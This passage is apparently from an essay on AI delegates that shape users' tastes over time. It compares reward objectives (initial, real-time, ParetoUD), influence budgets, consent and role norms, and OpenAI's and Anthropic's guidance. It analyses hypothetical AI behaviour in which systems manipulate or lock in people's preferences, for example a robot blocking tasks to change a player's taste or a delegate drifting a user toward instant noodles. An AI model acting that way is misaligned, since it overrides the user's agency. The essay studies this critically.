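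Initial reward goes to the other extreme, with the delegate ignoring every later change in the listener's taste. It would then seem to have no reason to cause one. This works well for the original listener. The main danger is what Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in, in which a system unnaturally keeps a person at a particular reward function. If the listener came to love hits through a friend, the delegate would keep playing albums until she stopped loving hits. Asking her again every month might not help, because if the delegate has kept her at her old taste, she will just report it again.

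Maximising initial reward and maximising real-time reward can give a helper opposite reasons to interfere. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a robot helps a player in a cooking video game, and she comes to like whichever job she does. Each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so she has more to enjoy if she likes handling onions. Suppose she starts out liking plates. A robot that maximises real-time reward has a reason to block the plates until she gives up and learns to like onions, while one that maximises initial reward has a reason to keep her away from the onions in case she starts to like them.

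Maximising a person's initial reward can also turn them against the preferences it is meant to serve. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case of Parfit's in which Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. If his assistant encourages him to become one, he comes to hate the life. An assistant that maximises his initial reward would keep him working as a poet, however miserable he was.

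A system can get stuck on a person's early preferences even if nobody chose initial reward as its objective. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests language models on months of generated conversation with users whose preferences change, and records the cause of each change. All 25 leading models chose outdated preferences more often than chance errors would explain. Better retrieval and memory didn't solve the problem, because the evidence for a change was an event in the user's life, not a stated preference. If Ines mentioned that she had started training for a marathon, a delegate built on such a model might keep sending her light dinners. Because the meals it sends can also shape her taste, the outdated estimate might even slow the change.

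Privileged reward lets designers pick the taste that seems best, which needn't be the first or the last. One version is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should serve what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. The objective works well if the designers pick well, but they have to choose for another person, and nobody can reach the ideal condition to report what they would want in it. Serving a privileged taste can also produce a person who hates the result, as Derek's case shows.

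### Comparing with life without the delegate

The remaining objectives use as their standard what the person's life would have been like without the delegate. The natural shifts reward scores each period by the taste she would have had then without the delegate. The 2022 simulations of recommenders used this score as a measurement, and here it is the objective. This objective avoids the worst of lock-in, because if she would have come to love hits on her own, the delegate scores hits by her new taste.

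Under natural shifts reward, the delegate gets no credit for helping a person develop a taste she wouldn't have found by herself. The delegate may still change her. If Derek would always have gone on dreaming of poetry, his assistant is rewarded for making him a poet.

Constrained real-time reward closes that gap by ruling out any policy that changes how her tastes develop. The delegate can then serve her current taste without gaining reward from a change in it. But it also can't teach her anything that would change her taste, even if she asks. In most of the examples Carroll and colleagues consider, the only policy left is to do nothing.

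ParetoUD, proposed in "AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions", is meant to allow good influence without requiring anyone to define which influence is good. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which a policy has if it scores at least as high as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. Among such policies, the delegate picks one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other would be better under one reward function without being worse under another.

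In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career they took up, but all of Taylor's possible selves agree that staying undecided is worst. An assistant may therefore encourage either career. This is the only one of the eight objectives that guarantees that having the system is no worse than not having it according to every one of the person's possible reward functions.

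For the music listener, however, the guarantee has the odd result that the rule forbids ten periods of albums but permits ten periods of hits. Without the delegate, she scores 45 by either taste. The albums score 60 by her original taste but only 30 by her adapted one, while the hits score 50 and 80 respectively.

Yet without the delegate she would only ever have her original taste, and she would also keep it if the delegate played only albums. A taste that only the delegate could create can therefore rule out the plan under which she would never develop it.

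A plan with *k* periods of hits scores 60 − *k* in total by the original taste and 30 + 5*k* by the adapted one. It therefore needs at least three periods of hits to be acceptable by the adapted taste. Each further period lowers the original taste's total by 1 point and raises the adapted taste's total by 5, so every plan with three to ten periods of hits is Pareto efficient. The rule gives the delegate no reason to choose three periods rather than ten.

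Whether the delegate may play only hits also depends on how much effort it saves her. If choosing music took no effort, she would score 55 on her own by either taste, and only an even split between hits and albums would pass. Once avoiding that effort is worth half a point a period, ten periods of hits pass too. A more convenient delegate may therefore change her tastes more, because the convenience makes up for music she likes less. Convenience is most of what a shopping or music assistant offers, so this could matter well beyond the example.

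We could remove the veto by consulting only the tastes she would have under the delegate's plan or without the delegate. This would resemble Pettigrew's proposed test for nudges, which requires a person to judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it. The all-albums plan would pass, because she would never acquire the taste that would lead her to object to it. But the all-hits plan would still pass too, since she would prefer it to life without the delegate under either taste, so we would need another reason to choose between the two plans.

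Alternatively, we could count only the tastes she would have without the delegate. Albums would then win outright, but the delegate would again get no credit for a taste she was glad to have acquired.

### How the objectives fit the three views

Real-time and myopic reward suit someone who thinks that a satisfied taste counts, whatever formed it, because neither depends on where a taste came from. Final reward fits this view less well, because it would use Ines's December tastes to rescore the Ethiopian dinners she ate and enjoyed with her January tastes. In the case of the delegate that makes people crave instant noodles, defenders of this view in effect used initial reward to judge the plan and real-time reward to choose the next dinner.

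The view that an adapted taste may not be the person's own fits natural shifts reward and constrained real-time reward better, because neither counts a taste in the delegate's favour if the delegate caused it. But this excludes too much, since on Colburn's test, a taste for southern curries that Ines acquired by noticing how good they are is fully her own, even if the delegate introduced her to them. Both objectives treat it the same as a taste she would lose if she learned how she acquired it. Someone who holds this view about adapted tastes should also reject the veto in ParetoUD, which gives every possible taste the same standing however it formed.

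Carroll and colleagues show why no formula of this kind could draw the distinction, using two cases with identical scores. Bob starts out with no interest in conspiracy theories, and scores being left alone at 10 and being shown one at −100. Seeing one turns him into a believer, who scores being left alone at −100 and being shown more at 100. Diana is tired, and an AI trainer can nudge her to work out. She scores being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. Once energised, she scores being left alone at −100 and a nudge at 100, even for times when she will be tired.

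The two cases have the same mathematical structure, but many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and might want it to nudge Diana. If they are right, no rule that considers only the states, actions and rewards can handle both cases correctly. One could reply that the model should include more, such as whether the change came from false beliefs. Carroll and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that anyone could write down everything relevant.

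*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) addresses the same problem in moral judgements, asking whether an AI should follow people's latest judgements, their earlier ones or some combination when their answers change over time. It recommends taking account of legitimate changes and ignoring illegitimate ones. An AI should follow later answers if they reflect well-formed preferences, and if someone's preferences haven't settled yet, researchers should keep presenting cases until they do. That advice suits a person who is still thinking a question through, but it suits Ines less well, since her preference for Thai food could settle because the delegate stopped offering anything else.

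Privileged reward is the natural choice for someone who thinks that a person can be worse off while satisfied. The strong version of that view privileges an objective standard, such as the value of a varied life, while the weak version privileges the person's own wider aims. The model doesn't represent the weak version very well, because its reward functions score what happens in the world and can't directly score a change from one reward function to another. Carroll and colleagues mention that a fuller model should include second-order preferences. A wish by Ines to become more adventurous would be one example.

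One could also compromise between the selves. Pettigrew has proposed that someone whose values change should decide by a weighted average of what her different selves want. Let *w* be the weight on the listener's original taste. Ten periods of albums are then worth 60*w* + 30(1 − *w*), and ten of hits 50*w* + 80(1 − *w*). Albums score higher only if *w* is more than five sixths. With equal weights, hits win by 65 to 45, mostly because the adapted taste's scores are more extreme. How to set the weights again depends on whether the two tastes are scored on the same scale.

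*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) raises a similar question about AI companions, but leaves open how much they should discount a user's long-term well-being relative to her present well-being. The weights are even harder to set if every passing mood counts as a separate self. Kanwal and Tran note that hunger and arousal change how patient people are and how they judge risks, and that people often plan to wait for something better but change their minds as the moment approaches. A delegate has to decide whether to treat what Ines wants at eleven at night as the preference of a different self with her own claim, or as the effect of hunger on the same person.

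### Many people and many delegates

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, extend this line of work from one person to a whole population in which everybody has a personal assistant. Each person's values are a point *V* in a space with many dimensions, and the assistant's estimate of them is another point, *M*. A third point, *E*, stands for the values that would suit current social conditions best, and it keeps moving. At each step, the assistant's estimate moves toward the person's values:

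new *M* = *M* + *λ*(*V* − *M*)

Meanwhile her values move toward the assistant's estimate, toward what conditions now favour and toward her neighbours' values, with some random exploration as well:

new *V* = *V* + *α*(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*) + neighbours' influence + exploration

Tomašev and colleagues call *α* "alignment strength", but it measures how strongly the assistant pulls a person toward its record of what she used to value. They prove that for one person, without neighbours or exploration, the long-run error always grows with *α* if conditions change at a steady rate. Her values end up (*α* + *λ*)/(*λw*) steps behind the conditions. With the paper's default settings, *α* = 0.1, *λ* = 0.1 and *w* = 0.05, she is 40 steps behind, compared with 20 if the assistant had no influence on her.

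She may not notice, because the gap between her values and the assistant's estimate is always 1/*λ* steps, or 10 here, however strongly the assistant holds her back. In the model, people keep using an assistant as long as it seems to understand them, even while both fall behind, which Tomašev and colleagues call a trust trap. They suggest that assistants learn faster and reduce their influence when conditions change. With *λ* = 0.5, the lag falls from 40 steps to 24.

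Faster learning helps in this model because the assistants pull people only toward their own past preferences. The music delegate, however, moves its listener to a taste she never had, and a delegate that instantly updated its estimate would switch to hits, with good reason, once she had adapted. So we can learn about lock-in from this model, but little about tastes that a delegate creates.

If people's values also shape social conditions, the delays compound. Suppose conditions move toward people's average values at a rate of 0.05 per step, with the other settings as before. Society then changes at half the speed it otherwise would if assistants don't influence anyone's values, and at a third of that speed if they do. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation.

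They also prove that when social ties are strong enough, groups that would do best with different values converge on the average. Two groups whose ideal values are +1 and −1 both end up near 0, which suits neither. But this theorem assumes that conditions stay fixed, so the assistants eventually match their users' values and stop influencing them. The convergence comes from the neighbours and would happen without any assistants.

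These results all measure people against *E*, so the model already assumes which values to serve. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, *E* works like a privileged reward. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that social conditions can worsen, for instance when protections for human rights erode. In that case, an assistant that held people to their earlier values might protect them, although the assistant's influence would count as a loss in the model.

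## What limits a delegate's influence on taste should have

None of Carroll and colleagues' eight objectives identifies the right tastes to serve in every case. Designers could instead let a delegate serve Ines's current tastes and limit how it may change them. Most researchers who propose such limits accept that a system that chooses for people will influence them, and that some of this influence is welcome. The difficulty is designing limits that allow only the welcome changes.

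### Asking before a taste changes

One answer is to ask users whether they want their tastes to change. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) criticises earlier methods, including Carroll and colleagues' penalty for unnatural shifts, for ignoring this question. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, to avoid missing a whole branch of cooking. A recommender that made mushrooms appealing would help this person, whereas withholding mushrooms would keep them stuck with a taste they don't want.

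The system would have to learn several kinds of second-order preference. Someone may wish they didn't enjoy a film without wanting to lose the taste for it, since many people are happy to keep their guilty pleasures. People also care about how their tastes change. Ines might be glad to come to love Thai food by cooking it with a friend, but annoyed to acquire the same taste because a restaurant chain paid to encourage it.

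Ashton and Franklin's ideal recommender would predict how a recommendation will change the user and ask whether she is comfortable with that change before showing it. It would also show her the tastes it has inferred. If it had inferred a love of 1970s musicals from a few evenings, she could tell it those evenings were unusual. This would have helped Ines in the first weeks, when she could have explained that her colleague was visiting.

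The proposal fits the view that a taste should be the person's own, since it gives authority to the changes she endorses. Colburn objects to influences that would stop working if the person knew about them, but Ashton and Franklin think people can be manipulated even when they know what is happening and how it works. So telling Ines that the delegate is changing her taste isn't enough, and the proposal also requires her to agree to it.

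Ashton and Franklin compare their proposal to film classification, which warns viewers about what a film contains but leaves them to guess how it will affect them. A delegate asking for Ines's consent would have to predict the effect on her tastes. If each Thai dinner raises her liking for Thai food by a tenth of a point, she has no reason to refuse any one of them. It would be more useful to ask whether she minds that, after a year of Thai dinners, she will probably prefer Thai food to Ethiopian. The delegate can't ask that until it can predict how her tastes change, and data from Thai dinners alone isn't enough for that.

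Second-order preferences can adapt too, as Friedman objected to Dworkin. Ashton and Franklin reply that these preferences are at least more stable than ordinary ones. A fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness might change that wish too. Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender could change someone's second-order preferences first and then obtain real consent to changes in the others. They leave it to further research to determine how easy this would be.

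It might not be very hard for a delegate to lead someone to accept a life she would once have refused, if it went slowly. In January, Ines would refuse to eat instant noodles every night, but she agrees to quicker dinners. After six months of quick dinners she cares more about speed and less about cooking, so she agrees to noodles on weeknights, and by the following winter she agrees to noodles every night. She consents sincerely to each change by the standards she has at the time, but nobody asks her about the whole series. The delegate could guard against this by recording her January standards and checking each step against them, but it would then also hold her to those standards if she had good reasons to outgrow them.

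### Dropping anchor or chasing the horizon

Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon*, describes a dilemma for AI advisers that help people live by their own values, which he calls the Anchoring Problem. An adviser can "chase the horizon" by following whatever values the user currently holds, or "drop anchor" by sticking to the ones she started with. An adviser that always chases the horizon indulges every lapse and whim, while one that never does treats real changes of mind as mistakes.

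Lang's adviser keeps one model of the user as she is and another of the person she wants to be, and gives the advice most likely to bring the two closer. Suppose the second model includes an aspiration to be vegetarian. When a generous host offers her meat, she asks the adviser what to do, and it reminds her of this aspiration. She says she doesn't recognise herself in it. The model may have been wrong from the start, she may have changed, or she may still hold the value and be making excuses. Saying that she never cared about avoiding meat suggests the model was wrong, and saying that she no longer cares suggests she has changed, but either could be an excuse.

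Lang proposes that the two of them talk it through, a process he calls co-reasoning, in which each must give the other reasons. The adviser can ask what has changed since last month, and whether she has found her principles too demanding before but lived up to them anyway. She has to defend only the claim that she now holds her new values, not the values themselves. The adviser requires more evidence for a sudden, large and poorly explained change than for a minor one with a clear motive. It can't overrule her, but it can decline to revise its models until she gives some support for her claim, and it waits if the conversation settles nothing.

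By default, the delegate sides with the values its user endorses after deliberation. Lang allows exceptions because people sometimes act better than their principles. Huckleberry Finn, for example, helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that doing so is wrong.

This is close to the weak version of the view that a person can be worse off while satisfied, because the standard is her own wider aims. The adviser tells her what it thinks she would tell herself if she were more like the person she wishes to be, instead of telling her what is good.

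The method works better for vegetarianism than for a taste that a delegate has produced. It casts the most doubt on abrupt changes, and Ines's taste changed gradually. Lang himself observes that values can shift so subtly that nobody notices until some event reveals the change. His example also begins with a disagreement between the user and the adviser. By December, Ines and her delegate agree about Thai food, so neither has a reason to start the conversation. The delegate would have to question her when its record looks best. Even then, she might have few reasons to offer if her taste came from habit.

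Lang also worries that an adviser could plant the values it is supposed to describe. A user who thinks the adviser knows her better than she knows herself may accept a false claim about what she values, and accepting it may make it true. He thinks some influence is unavoidable, and that advertisers, friends and family already influence people. Users could decide how much influence they want. If a user has no strong opinion, the adviser should by default stick to factual claims and state them in the least biasing way it can.

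### An argument between unequal sides

Queloz (2025), in *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas*, thinks that these safeguards neglect politics. He argues that personalised advisers may help keep domination in place by turning injustices into personal challenges for the user to overcome. Lang quotes him as saying that the worst danger is that somebody uses the advisers to manipulate people with much less power. Even an honest adviser has an unfair advantage in a dispute about what the user really values. It can tell her that she felt differently on 132 earlier occasions and that her present opinion is an outlier, which she will find hard to resist even if the adviser is wrong.

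Lang (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, replies that an adviser built to his design would take in information only from its user. Outsiders could then influence her only indirectly, through the assumptions developers have to build in, such as a theory of how values change. He suggests that developers may need to disclose these assumptions. He concedes that it is a separate and difficult problem to make companies comply, or to check that a supposedly personalised adviser isn't secretly promoting someone else's values.

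Lang accepts the description of the 132 occasions but doesn't think it describes a fault. If thirty close friends and relatives gave you the same evidence, or you found the same pattern in years of your own diaries, you should find it hard to dismiss.

This comparison doesn't apply to Ines, because the delegate chose the three hundred dinners in its log, whereas a diary would record her feelings about events that it mostly didn't influence. Friends who had served her only Thai food for a year would be poor witnesses to whether she prefers it. An adviser's records deserve the weight Lang gives them only where the adviser had little influence over the experiences they record.

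Shutting out third parties wouldn't have helped her either, because the delegate's first mistake came from her own orders. A delegate that buys things also can't shut third parties out, since it needs prices and menus from businesses that want to sell to her.

Lang accepts that preventing domination should come before helping people to fulfil their aspirations, and that the public should be able to contest the norms behind an adviser. But he resists Queloz's further demand that advisers recognise civic burdens that nobody can treat as a personal matter. He says an adviser that pushed such beliefs on a user who didn't share them would no longer be personalised.

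### A budget for influence

A slow drift that no conversation brings up would still show in a measurement of how far the person has moved. Kanwal and Tran propose to limit that distance. They compare the delegate's policy *π* with a baseline policy *π*₀, which stands for how the person would otherwise have developed. With *θ*(*t*) for her preferences at step *t*, E for an average over the ways things could turn out, and *d* for some measure of distance, the delegate's influence at step *t* is

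Δ(*t*) = *d*(E[*θ*(*t*)] under *π*, E[*θ*(*t*)] under *π*₀)

A policy is acceptable only if it meets two conditions:

- **Total influence.** The sum of Δ(*t*) over all steps is at most *B*.
- **Influence at each step.** Δ(*t*) is at most *δ*max at every step.

If *B* is zero, the delegate must leave her preferences as they would have been under the baseline, which is nearly the same as constrained real-time reward. A larger *B* lets it influence them somewhat.

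Suppose Ines's liking for Thai food would stay at 6 out of 10 without the delegate. With the delegate, it rises by half a point a month until it reaches 8 in the fourth month, and stays there for the rest of the year. If we measure distance by the difference between the ratings, the monthly gaps are 0.5, 1 and 1.5, followed by nine gaps of 2, which add up to 21. A limit of *B* = 12 on the total would stop the delegate in the eighth month, and a limit of *δ*max = 1 on each month's gap would stop it in the third.

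The total is 21 whether Ines discovered how good southern curries are or merely got used to them while eating in front of the television. The formula compares her preferences with what they would have been, but doesn't include how they changed, so a cap on the total can't allow one change and forbid the other. The cap may even restrict better-justified changes more, because a taste based on the qualities of the food seems more likely to last than a craze, and a lasting taste uses more of the budget. A craze that puts her 2 points above the baseline for two months uses 4 points, while an equally strong taste that lasts all year uses 24.

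Kanwal and Tran describe *δ*max as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula limits how far she may be from the baseline at any time. With *δ*max = 1, the delegate could raise her liking by a point overnight but couldn't raise it by 2 points even over ten years. To limit speed, the formula would have to restrict how much the gap may grow from one step to the next, which in this example is half a point a month.

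Using averages causes another problem. Suppose a delegate tosses a coin in January and, depending on the result, raises or lowers her liking for Thai food by 2 points. Her average liking is still 6, so the measured influence is zero, although her liking is certain to change. Measuring the distance in each possible future before averaging would fix this. Kanwal and Tran present their formulas as a sketch for others to refine, and both repairs are easy to make.

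It is much harder to make a cap account for what caused a change in taste. One option is a more generous baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that an educational system might be compared with a human tutor, so that ordinary learning wouldn't count against it. For Ines, the baseline could be a friend who knows the city's restaurants. But then someone has to decide how much a good friend would have changed her, and a cap seemed to make that kind of judgement unnecessary. Kanwal and Tran also concede that a baseline of no intervention doesn't suit cases such as addiction, where the person is already on a harmful path. A delegate that helped a smoker to stop wanting cigarettes would use up its budget doing so.

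The cap is only one of five constraints in their framework. Under the others, a system should

- keep conflict between a person's short-term wants and her deeper commitments low;
- leave her satisfied with the whole history when she judges it by her final preferences;
- avoid making her more mistaken about facts that affect what she wants;
- keep her options open while it is unsure what she wants.

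The constraint on factual error would rule out the case in which Ines comes to believe, wrongly, that no Ethiopian restaurant delivers to her street. But whether she has fallen into a habit or discovered a taste, she can be free of inner conflict, content with her year, right about the facts and able to order something else, so none of the constraints clearly separates the two.

Kanwal and Tran add that requirements should grow with a system's influence, so a system with limited and passing effects may need none. That seems right, and it suggests using caps where a large change would be alarming whatever caused it. If a news delegate moved someone's politics a long way in a month, it would be reasonable to stop and find out why. An equally large change in their taste in food would be less worrying.

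### Control and explanation

To tell a good change in taste from a bad one, someone has to know what caused it. Brown proposes that recommenders explain their choices and give people more control over them. Both proposals follow from the view that a person's tastes should be their own. Explanations would let people judge what a recommendation implies about them. If people had more control, the system would recommend what they say they want to be shown instead of what their behaviour seems to reveal they want.

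A useful explanation has to be specific. Brown argues that "Users like you enjoyed this" is worthless unless the person knows whether "like you" refers to her behaviour or her address. In February, the delegate could have told Ines that it was sending Thai because she ordered it several times in the week of her colleague's visit, and she would have seen the mistake at once. By December, the delegate could truthfully say that it sent tonight's curry because she has rated three hundred curries highly, but that explanation leaves out the orders that led it to start sending Thai. So the delegate would need to keep the history of each estimate as well as the evidence that supports it now.

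With a history of this kind, Ines could take Colburn's test for covert influence instead of imagining the result. But companies may not be able to provide one because, as Brown notes, the most sophisticated recommenders are the hardest to explain. Brown also notes that many people see no value in the controls they already have. That evidence comes from small controls, such as a button for seeing fewer posts of a certain kind, so people might make more use of a system they can talk to. Ines had no complaints, so she would have had little reason to use either.

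Control can also limit discovery. If Ellie House had chosen every playlist herself, she would probably never have found the one that made her wonder about her sexuality. Brown suggests that the system mention the patterns it finds and ask whether the person wants to see more. A delegate could likewise offer Ines an unfamiliar cuisine and tell her why, so she still finds things she wouldn't have thought to request.

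### The duties of a role

The limits described so far depend on what Ines wants, or on how far her wants have moved. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton, 2024) argues that preferences are a poor summary of what people value, and that rational choice theory doesn't establish which preferences are acceptable. It argues that developers should instead align an AI system with norms suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should help negotiate those norms.

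Human agents already work under norms like this. A buyer who acts for a client shouldn't take secret payments from sellers, present a guess as knowledge or make the client dependent to secure future fees. If delegates had the same duties, the company that let a Thai chain pay for an early lead would have breached them, whatever happened to Ines's taste. A cap on influence wouldn't rule out the payment, because the payment doesn't change how far her taste moves. Enoch's account left the question of the payment open, but a rule against secret commissions settles it because the rule concerns only what the company did.

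For the same reason, the approach doesn't fit neatly with any of the three views of Ines's case. Those views concern whether the dinner serves her interests, and a role norm can leave that question open.

It helps less when the delegate makes an honest mistake. Ordering Thai for someone who seems to like Thai breaks no obvious duty. One could add a duty to check occasionally whether an early guess was right, much as a doctor reviews a long-standing prescription, but people would have to agree on how often to check and how many disappointing dinners the user should risk. The role is also new, so it has little settled practice to draw on. If people work out its norms only after years of living with delegates, they may by then expect less of delegates.

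### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Two large developers have published documents on how their models should treat the people they serve. One is OpenAI, which revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published by OpenAI, explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement where instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. One of the new version's five values is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

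Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage that bears most directly on Ines. OpenAI doesn't want a model that aims only at immediate approval. It also doesn't want one that privately decides what someone "really" wants, because such a model "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think. If the user is about to send an angry email that they may regret, the model can say so. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would conclude as "a decision the user has already made".

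This is closest to Bruckner's version of the view that a satisfied taste counts, in which the test is the person's own appraisal of the taste. A delegate that followed the passage could ask Ines whether she approves of her taste and send the curry if she does. It couldn't switch her to Ethiopian food on the grounds that a better-informed Ines would supposedly choose it, so the passage rules out the strong version of the view that she can be worse off while satisfied.

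The passage is easier to apply to an email than to a year of dinner orders. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. In Ines's case, no single order goes against anything she wants, so the delegate would not clearly need to speak up on any given evening. Its job also requires it to act on forecasts every night. One way to reconcile this with the passage is to say that Ines has authorised it to guess what she would like for dinner, but not which tastes she would like to acquire.

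Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec, which he treats as a set of principles and rules of action, with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and to care about their long-term well-being. It accepts reliance on Claude that people would endorse on reflection. For instance, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude because it adds something to their lives, as a trusted friend does, and not out of compulsion. One test it offers for manipulation is whether Claude would be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone.

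The disclosure test is close to Colburn's idea of covert influence, and the condition on reliance resembles Frankfurt's account of desires that a person accepts as her own. So on influence, the constitution is closest to the view that a person's tastes should be her own. Its concern for long-term well-being also moves it toward the weak version of the view that a satisfied person can be worse off.

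In Ines's case, these standards would condemn secret payments from a Thai chain, which the company would hardly want to disclose. They are more lenient about the honest mistake, because she would probably endorse relying on software for her dinners, and the delegate could comfortably tell her that she has grown used to Thai food. But she would be giving her answer in December, after a year of deliveries. A delegate built on either company's model could partly address this by asking her in January which changes in her tastes she would welcome, and showing her that answer when it asks again.
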